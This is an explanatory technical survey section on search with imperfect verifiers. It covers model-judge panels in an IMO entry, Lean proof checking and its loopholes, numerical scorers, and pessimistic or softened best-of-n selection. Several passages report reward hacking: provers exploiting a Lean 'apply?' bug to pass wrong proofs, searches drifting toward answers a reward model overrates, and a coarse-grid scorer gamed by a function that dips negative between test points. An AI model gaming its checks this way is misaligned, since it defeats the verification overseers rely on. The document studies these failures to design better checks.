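*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The system depends almost entirely on model judges, and the IMO tests it because official human graders mark the results. It wrote proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker, and used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning.

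For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs in the first round. Each of the two specialised versions then judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If the system accepted none, it took up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, added the judges' criticisms and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds.

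In a second stage, the system chose among at most three finalists per problem. Each of the three versions marked every finalist 16 times on the Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average over its 48 marks.

The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold. Four of its proofs earned full marks, but those for Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. The search judges' scores corresponded to a total of about 32. After the contest, the researchers had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 mark the proofs, and its total was also about 32. The whole difference from the official result came from Problems 3 and 6.

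The search judges had not accepted either of those two proofs. A search ends after the round in which the system accepts a proof, and the paper's account of computing time shows that the searches on Problems 3 and 6 ran until the contest cutoff. The submitted proofs were simply the highest-ranked ones available. (The text of the paper loosely calls all six submitted proofs "accepted".)

So the strict panel did not wrongly accept any proof in the contest. The other four problems account for 28 points, so each set of model graders gave the two weak proofs about four points in total, compared with two from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues interpret this difference as a blind spot that the model graders share. That is plausible, because the jury came from other companies and made an error of the same size. But the evidence is a two-point difference in partial credit, and the model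 graders did not have the official marking scheme.

### What unanimity achieved

Moshkov and colleagues got better evidence about the panel from a larger test, in which they compared several acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems. They counted a proof as correct if the outside jury gave it 7 out of 7.

| Judges | Full marks required | Correct proofs accepted (t) | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | t/f |
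|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 77% | 32% | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 31% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 19% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Both specialised versions | 14 of 16 | 41% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 69% | 25% | 2.7 |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 17% | 1.1% | 15 |

A quarter of the wrong proofs got full marks from at least 12 of the 16 judgments, so a majority vote would have accepted at least that many. Very few got full marks from all 16. The two specialised versions also caught different errors. On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, six of which the other specialised version rejected. The researchers chose many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but don't describe ordinary proofs. The best ratios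 are also based on only two wrongly accepted proofs.

Requiring unanimity can work worse than using a single judge. In the made-up panel at the start of this section, nine judges would all accept a correct answer 13% of the time and a wrong one 4.8% of the time. That lowers t/f from 4 to 2.8, because each judge is more likely to accept the most plausible wrong answers than the correct ones. Requiring unanimity helps if all the judges accept correct answers more reliably than they accept the most deceptive wrong ones.

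The strict rule rejected 81% of the correct proofs in the test. This did less harm than one might expect, because a rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or submit it if nothing better turned up. Accepting a wrong proof, however, would have ended the search on that problem.

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted. One of the other two received 6 points because of a minor formal slip. The last received 0 because it relied on an invalid argument about rearranging columns, and a counterexample disproves its result. Each of the three versions had judged both proofs eight times and given them full marks every time, so no voting rule over the 24 judgments of each proof could have separated these two from the best proofs. The panel could have accepted more flawed proofs than the jury found, since the jury also consists of language models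 and could share the panel's mistakes.

More judgments did help with deciding which proofs to develop. In a separate experiment, the researchers screened each first-round proof with three judgments instead of up to 64 and kept only the top 32 proofs. For problems that the full system had solved in a later round, they traced each accepted proof back to the first-round attempt it grew out of. The lighter screening had discarded that attempt on 44% of these problems. Human experts found 13 of the 14 accepted proofs that grew out of discarded attempts fully correct, and the other was for a problem whose statement omitted some assumptions.

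Longer search also helped on one of the two problems that the system had failed. During the contest, it had found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes, and the rest of the 4.5 hours allowed for each day's problems brought no improvement. The researchers let the search continue after the contest. On Problem 6, after almost eight and a half hours in total, the eighth round produced a new proof that the judges ranked above the submitted one but still did not accept. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave it 4 points out of 7, whereas the official graders had given the earlier proof 1. This improvement took another 610 million tokens and about 890 GPU-hours, more than half the computing time used to find all six submitted proofs. On Problem 3, the extra search found nothing better.

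## Proof checkers, games and exact scoring: where search keeps paying

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If that program never accepts a wrong proof, the false positive rate f is zero. As shown earlier, the probability of success after N samples is then 1 − (1 − tp)^N, where p is the solve rate and t is the true positive rate. Only the generator and the number of samples keep it below 100%. At p = 0.001 and t = 1, it is 63% after 1,000 samples and 99% after 5,000, whereas a false positive rate of 0.001 would cap it at 50%.

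Failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm, because the checker rejects every wrong answer. If each attempt costs 2 cents to generate and check and succeeds with probability 0.001, a success costs $20 on average. The only reason to stop is that another attempt isn't worth its price.

### What a proof checker checks

Most recent theorem-proving work with language models uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel checks finished proofs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement.

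For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even can start from a = k + k and b = m + m for some whole numbers k and m, since that is what "even" means. The proof must give a number whose double is a + b, here k + m, and then get from a + b to (k + m) + (k + m) by steps that each apply a known rule, such as the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. The kernel checks that every rule applies exactly as the proof uses it, and rejects the proof if the number is wrong or a step is missing.

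People and models rarely write out all these steps. Instead, they use tactics, commands that search for the details and assemble a full proof. A tactic can be complicated and have bugs, but the kernel checks the proof it produces.

The generator's reliability therefore affects how often its proofs pass, but not how much to trust a proof that has passed. Accepted proofs from a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time are as sound as those from a model that is rarely wrong. Unit tests differ because they accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's.

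Correct ideas can still fail, because the kernel accepts only complete proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One step in the proof of a well-known theorem about randomised algorithms is that a computer can combine certain strings of bits in polynomial time. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention when he wrote the proof by hand, but it is very complicated to formalise. Claude could manage the probabilistic argument, which looks harder, although short inputs had to be handled separately because one inequality fails for them.

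This kind of difficulty lowers the solve rate but doesn't create a ceiling, and better generators can overcome it. Fortnow had started the post to explain why an OpenAI result about computation with little memory had no Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before the post went up.

### How far more samples take a prover

The usual benchmark is miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in a formal language, 244 of which form the test set. The table gives coverage, the share of test problems with at least one accepted proof, using results from *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026). Because the kernel picks out the accepted proofs, a user would get a proof for the same share of problems.

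| Prover and number of parameters | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover, 7 billion | 46.3% at 128 samples | 50.0% at 65,536 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 58.6% at 1 sample | 82.0% at 8,192 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion | 86.1% at 32 samples | 89.8% at 2,048 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion | 89.8% at 32 samples | 93.0% at 2,048 |

Every prover gains from a larger budget, but the gains get expensive. With 512 times as many samples, the 2024 model solved nine more problems. Its 2025 successor has the same number of parameters and solved more problems with one sample than the older model did with 65,536. Likewise, the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover needed 2,048 samples to do as well as the 32-billion-parameter version did with 32. (Researchers use several slightly different versions of miniF2F, so small gaps between papers mean little.)

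At 2,048 samples, the larger Pythagoras-Prover left 17 problems unsolved. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 formal statements across the benchmark's validation and test sets that were unprovable as written, because of errors such as missing brackets. A sound checker rejects every attempt to prove such a statement, however many samples the prover draws.

Drawing independent samples is also a crude way to use compute. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that revises its proofs using Lean's error messages. It proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO in its lightest setting with these revisions, but needed 8,192 samples without them. Unlike feedback from unit tests, Lean's messages can raise p without raising f.

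In its heaviest setting, Seed-Prover starts with a pool of conjectures related to the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and saves those it proves as lemmas. It then gives several hundred of the top-ranked lemmas to the part of the system that attempts the main proof. A checked lemma is certain to be true, unlike a step that a process reward model has scored highly. The ranking is still a guess about which lemmas will be useful, and a bad guess can waste computing time but can't make the final proof wrong.

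Google DeepMind's AlphaProof improves its generator for each hard problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how its developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, producing some 80 million formal statements for training. When AlphaProof meets a hard problem, it does more reinforcement learning on that problem and variants of it, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Training a model on its own accepted answers is dangerous with an imperfect verifier, because wrong answers that pass become training examples. In Lean, every accepted proof is valid for its formal statement, so even a badly translated problem gives valid practice at proving things.

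AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). The same paper reports that a later version of Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

### Research problems in 2026

In July 2026, work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. The conjecture was that a polynomial map is invertible, so that no two points end up in the same place, if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. This determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point.

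The counterexample is a map in three variables. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a short calculation gives a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere. The map has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

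The check is easy, but blind search would almost certainly have failed. A map of degree seven, like this one, has only 360 coefficients to choose, while about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example. Even with a perfect verifier, a random generator would make p so close to zero that no realistic number of samples would be enough.

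The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 needed a much longer proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's algorithm takes time

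(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where m is the number of conditions. This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c, so the hypothesis is false. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow had not gone through the proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as refuted. By then there was a Lean proof from OpenAI, a separate paper from Anthropic, and two simplified proofs by other researchers.

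These successes show that the generator could solve these problems, but not how often it solves open problems in general. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released solutions, with Lean formalisations, to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each cost less than $2,000 at the company's prices for a public model, but that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each.

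One of the problems OpenAI solved was about repeated quantum games, and Henry Yuen had been hoping to return to it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on it about a month earlier, without much progress. The improvement came from a better generator, as it did on miniF2F.

### Games: exact results, learned estimates

Board games also have an exact check, because the rules decide who won. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program can confirm a win with certainty only after a player completes the connection. It can't play 1,000 games against an opponent and submit the one it won. To choose a move mid-game, it needs an estimate of who is ahead.

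AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns this estimate. Its neural network suggests moves and predicts the winner, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. The network learns from games the program plays against itself, each labeled with its actual result.

The network's prediction is imperfect, like a reward model's score, so search could favour positions that the network overrates. Such errors in judging unfinished games caused the cases described earlier, in which looking further ahead led to worse moves. But AlphaZero also searches during training. If the search leads it into positions that the network overrates, it tends to lose those games, and training on the results corrects the network. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons gets no such correction when best-of-N starts to favour answers that it overrates.

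Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero models on Hex boards of different sizes to measure how strength depends on compute. Search during play could substitute for training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a model could cut its compute during play by a similar factor and remain equally strong. A developer who expects to play many games would therefore train longer, while one who needs only a few could train less and search more.

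*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed some of these results, in which training stayed fixed and only the number of positions searched during play varied. A curve fitted to part of the data accurately predicted playing strength, measured against perfect play, at larger amounts of search. Such forecasts can fail badly for best-of-N with a learned score, as shown earlier. But Hex is only one game, and because its rules are fixed, a model can be trained on as many correctly labelled games as the budget allows.

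### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which a person or model wrote. If that statement doesn't express the intended problem, a valid proof of it can still answer the problem incorrectly.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a clear case in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem concerns an infinite word whose smallest period is N. The formal version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word could meet the requirement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics.

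A true statement can also become false when it is translated into Lean. In one problem from the FormalMath benchmark, the claim is that every number of the form a² + 1 can also be written as b² − 4b + 5, where b is a positive whole number. This is true, but the formal version does the arithmetic in natural numbers, where Lean replaces any negative difference with zero. For b = 1 the expression should equal 2, but Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. The formal claim is false because no value of b gives 2, which is 1² + 1.

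Unprovable statements lower provers' benchmark scores, while statements that are too weak raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing statements that were too weak in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the scores of the provers they tested.

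A weak formal statement is a bigger problem when the aim is to solve an open problem. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's problems, but that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Suppose a system works on 100 open problems, and five of the formal statements are trivial by accident. If it solves 1% of the correctly stated problems, it will produce about six proofs, five of which are worthless. Precision is then 16%, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly. If the system instead solves half of the correctly stated problems, precision rises to 90%.

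Sampling more proofs of a mistranslated statement can't fix the translation, and sampling new translations until one has a proof can make matters worse. If the correct statement is beyond the prover and each new translation has a 3% chance of being wrong but trivially provable, the system has a 78% chance of a false success within 50 translations. Writing and checking the statement before the search begins avoids selecting translations because they are easy to prove.

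### How often translation goes wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. That is roughly four per 100 problems, but it isn't a reliable error rate because the same problem often appears in several versions, half of the certified defects come from a single benchmark, and automatic checks can't determine whether a provable statement expresses the original problem.

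*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how faithfully eight systems translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed, even if its meaning differs from the original. The researchers counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled and two model judges from different families both approved it. For the system that used tools, 87.2% of translations compiled but only 57.7% also passed both judges, so about a third of those that compiled were not counted as faithful. Across all eight systems, the gap between the two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

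These judges rarely approved an unfaithful translation but rejected some faithful ones, so the gaps overstate the errors. A closer review of seven systems found that real translation errors made up 78% to 100% of the gap for six of them. In an older comparison from *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), a leading translation model with a reported accuracy of 97% scored 67% when a Lean expert judged it.

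A system that translates a problem, proves it and reports success has a sound verifier for the proof but an imperfect one for the translation. If model judges approve the translation, shared mistakes are a problem again. Fortnow remarks in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, because AI can generate it. A reader replied that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised.

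For a single important theorem, an expert can read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is false, but the proof gives no faster way to solve any 3-SAT problem that anyone will ever have. Lean's kernel checked the proof of the formal statement, which did not cover whether the algorithm was useful in practice.

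### When the checked proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The company released a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that some steps differ.

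One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and its proof uses a different series. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They point out that an intermediate lemma in the paper could be wrong without Lean detecting it.

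They give a much simpler example of how this can happen. A user gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored the polynomial incorrectly. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof. The Lean proof confirmed that the theorem was true, but it would have misled a user who wanted to know whether the original argument was sound.

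Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, but people can still check a particular statement carefully.

### Added axioms and software bugs

An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. If a file includes the theorem to be proved as an axiom, a prover can finish by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 such uses of axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. Lean also adds a theorem's statement to the environment when its proof is only "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, so a later proof can cite it as an established fact.

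The package *p-neq-np-lean*, listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, advertises a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP. It has no missing proofs but adds two axioms, which its developer describes as classical results with published proofs. The kernel therefore confirms only that the theorem follows if both axioms are true as written. P versus NP remains open. Another P versus NP project on Reservoir used the kernel to prove that some of its own assumptions are self-contradictory, so a proof checker can help expose bad assumptions as well as hide them.

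Bugs in the software around the kernel have also let wrong proofs through. Before Lean 4.20.0, the search command "apply?" could fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder without the usual warning. Combined with a certain type error, this made Lean drop the theorem before it reached the kernel and report no problem. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one of them on miniF2F. One problem in 244 hardly changes the miniF2F score, but reinforcement learning would reward a model for using the trick again. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

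Another command, "native_decide", settles a question by running compiled code, so the user has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements this way. A newer tool, comparator, checks a proof against a short list of permitted axioms and rejects proofs that use such commands, though it doesn't protect against every fault like the one with "apply?".

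Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, considers bugs a smaller worry than theorems coded into Lean incorrectly (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). The documented cases support this, since they include far more faulty statements than proofs that exploited a bug. But even a very small f matters more as N grows, and a system that makes millions of attempts could find a bug that no human user would come across by accident.

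### Numerical scorers

Some searches use a numerical score instead of a proof. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, repeatedly have a language model rewrite a program, then run each version and build on those that score well. If the program's output is a finite object, such as a set of points with no three in a line, a scorer can check every condition exactly, which makes the score as reliable as the rules of a game.

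A scorer that checks a condition only approximately is an imperfect verifier. Suppose the task is to find the nonnegative function with the lowest average on the interval from 0 to 1, and the scorer tests for negative values only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −1000·sin²(100πx) equals zero at all 101 of these points, but it is negative everywhere between them and averages −500. The lowest average a valid function can have is zero, so the scorer would rank this invalid function above every valid one.

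Random sampling would seldom produce such a function, but a search that builds on its best versions can reach it in stages. A function that dips slightly below zero between two test points gets a slightly better score, and the next version can dip further. A finer grid only makes the dips narrower. To rule them out, the scorer has to prove that the condition holds on the whole interval, for example by calculating a guaranteed lower bound between each pair of neighbouring points.

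## Choosing how many samples to draw and how hard to select

Most tasks have no proof checker or exact score. A user with an imperfect verifier can still choose how many answers to draw, how strongly to favour high scores, how much checking to do, and when to submit nothing.

### Why use an imperfect verifier at all

An alternative to verification is to train the model to imitate good solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare the two approaches when a model may write up to H tokens per problem. The imitating model trains on n correct solutions from an expert. For verification, an annotator labels n of the model's own attempts, and a verifier trained on those labels guides further training or selection. An attempt earns one point for each token left in the budget after it reaches the correct answer,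 so shorter solutions earn more and failures earn nothing.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, imitation falls short of the best expert by at least H/√n in the worst case, while verification falls short by at most H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, imitation's shortfall grows like √H and verification's stays constant. When H and n are both 10,000, the shortfall is about 100 tokens for imitation and 1 token for verification.

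The proof assumes that the model's attempts vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer, and that a fixed share of them do clearly better than the average. On MATH, about a quarter of the correct attempts did clearly better. The proof also assumes that the expert stays fairly close to the original model and that the number of labels grows at least as fast as the token budget.

The last assumption matters most here because it means the verifier keeps improving as the budget grows. In a toy experiment with a fixed number of labels, the model trained with a verifier began to fall behind the expert at large budgets, probably because the verifier became less accurate. The theorem is therefore compatible with a ceiling for any fixed verifier.

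In tests on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N with a trained verifier needed about an eighth as many tokens as imitation for the same accuracy. Imitation was 2.1 points better on the problems whose solutions varied least.

### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N, a single number sets both how many answers the method draws and how strongly it selects among them. Huang and colleagues proposed a method with a separate setting for each, called InferenceTimePessimism:

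1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − c)/β). The user chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cut-off c so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through a batch of N answers and accept each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could get. Return the first accepted answer.

If the algorithm accepts nothing, it returns one more random sample. (In their experiments, the researchers returned the highest-scoring answer instead.)

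Suppose 10% of a generator's answers score 1.0, 10% score 0.8, 30% score 0.6 and 50% score 0.2, and 1.0 is the highest possible score. With many samples, the method returns answers with each score in these proportions:

| β | Cut-off c | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 48% | 28% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 28% | 21% | 44% | 7% |

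At β = 0.1, selection makes the top answers 4.8 times as likely as in a single draw, whether N is 1,000 or a million. Extra samples only improve the estimate of c and the chance of accepting an answer. Best-of-N, however, can make a rare answer up to N times as likely.

This prevents the worst failures of best-of-N. In an earlier example, one sample in 10,000 was a kind of wrong answer that the reward model scored highest, so best-of-N almost always returned it at very large N. Suppose that wrong answer scores 1, correct answers score 0.99, other wrong answers score 0, and the solve rate is 10%. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.003 then returns the top-scoring wrong answer about 0.1% of the time, however large N gets.

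Let ε again be the reward model's root-mean-square error and C the average factor by which a better comparison system raises the probability of the answers it returns. Ignoring constants, the method falls short of that system by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The term βC is the loss from selecting too cautiously, and ε²/β is the loss from trusting the scores too much. The bound is smallest when β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and each term is about 0.03. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, N must be at least on the order of 1/β, which is a few hundred here. The guarantee then holds for every larger N, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-N eventually rises. Accuracy may still decline somewhat if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

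Setting β this way requires knowing C and ε for each prompt. Users normally know neither, so they have to tune β on problems with known answers. This is still an improvement on best-of-N, which in some cases can't match the guarantee at any N, even if the user knows C and ε.

Huang and colleagues used the best β for each combination of task and reward model when they compared the two methods. The table shows the relative change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy between a single sample and a budget of 8,192 samples.

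| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| MATH, pessimistic | +3.4% | +18.4% | +41.5% | +26.7% |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |

With OASST on GSM8K, the pessimistic method avoided the loss but gained almost nothing. With the better reward models, the two methods mostly did about equally well, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues think this is because answers to these tasks are graded only as right or wrong, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the best possible in that case. They expect a larger difference under finer grading, for example if graders also judged the reasoning.

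Yu and colleagues, who measured the declines with OASST on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, consider the method too conservative. They think it rejects some answers that are slightly unusual but better than the generator's usual ones. They propose another form of pessimism, called caution, and report that its accuracy kept improving with N, while best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell.

### Softened best-of-n and how to tune it

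Softened best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring high scores. It returns answer i with probability

e^(λsᵢ) / (e^(λs₁) + … + e^(λsₙ)),

where sᵢ is the answer's score. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n.

In the earlier example with six answers, best-of-six always returns B (quality 6) and passes over E (quality 8). Softened selection with λ = 0.5 returns B 55% of the time and E 20% of the time, for an average quality of 6.2. A random pick averages 5.5.

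Khalaf and colleagues introduced an algorithm, HedgeTune, that chooses λ or n. It needs a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. HedgeTune first converts each reward-model score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and writes r(u) for the true quality at that percentile. The winner of best-of-n has a percentile with density n·u^(n−1), so its expected quality is

n ∫₀¹ r(u) u^(n−1) du.

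HedgeTune looks for the n at which this stops rising, where its derivative with respect to n is zero. For softened best-of-n, the derivative is zero when score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the method returns. If the correlation is still positive, the higher-scoring of these answers tend to be better, so a larger λ would help.

As an example, let the true quality of an answer equal its percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

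(n/(n + 1)) · 0.95^(n+1),

which peaks at 0.62 with four samples and falls to 0.07 with 50. If n is very large, softened best-of-n with the best λ reaches 0.59. Softening recovers most of the quality that would otherwise be lost at large n, but here it's slightly better, and much cheaper, to draw only four answers.

Khalaf and colleagues tested softening on 60,000 responses that a small language model wrote to one summarisation prompt. They made the reward-model score equal to the true score except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected the top 5% of responses, the best λ raised expected true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples.

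They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which they treated as the truth. They sometimes flipped a quarter of the labels. Where the quality of best-of-n answers rose and then fell as n grew, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. Some reward models ranked answers so badly that any selection lowered quality, and for those the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

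HedgeTune assumes that quality has at most one peak, but as discussed earlier, quality can change direction more than once. It's therefore safer to look at the whole curve than to stop at the first point where the derivative is zero. The true scores can also be hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration using a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but then errors in that judge or reward model affect the tuning.

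(They also propose drawing a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable, and returning the best. This closely approximates the theoretical ideal of weighting all possible answers by e^(λ·score), and has only one setting to tune.)

Softening had a limited effect in a test on robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used verifier scores to choose among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robot model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The softened method, at good settings, raised this by 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the highest rate of safe completion and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

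### More answers or more checks

Checking also uses compute, especially when the verifier is a language model that reasons at length. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared using a fixed compute budget entirely for majority voting with using part of it for checks. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems, and a fine-tuned copy checked each solution up to 32 times and averaged the verdicts. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks could use as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

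Checking matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed 8 times as much compute to do so. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. The improvement was larger on hard problems, reaching a relative 30% at the hardest MATH level. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, checking nearly doubled voting's success rate but used 256 times the compute.

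Voting stops improving after about 128 solutions. Until then, generating another solution is usually a better use of compute than running another check. Beyond that point, only a better way of choosing among the solutions can help.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a budget B between solutions and checks. The optimal number of solutions grew as B^0.57 and the optimal number of checks per solution as B^0.39. With ten times the budget, a user would draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

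How many samples to draw and how hard to select also depend on how much compute the verifier uses. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score a solution in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model took 2% as much compute as generating them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a verifier that does write out its reasoning, took about 1.5 times as much compute as generating them.

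The cheap score worked poorly by itself but well in combination with voting. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem.

| Selection method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The method in the last row groups solutions by final answer, averages the scores in each group, and subtracts 0.5 · ln N/(k + 1), where k is the number of solutions in the group. With N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. A single solution with a perfect score of 1 therefore ranks below an answer that appears 15 times with an average score of 0.5. The penalty guards against rare, overrated answers, as InferenceTimePessimism does, but it would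 also reject a rare correct answer that the scorer had scored highly.

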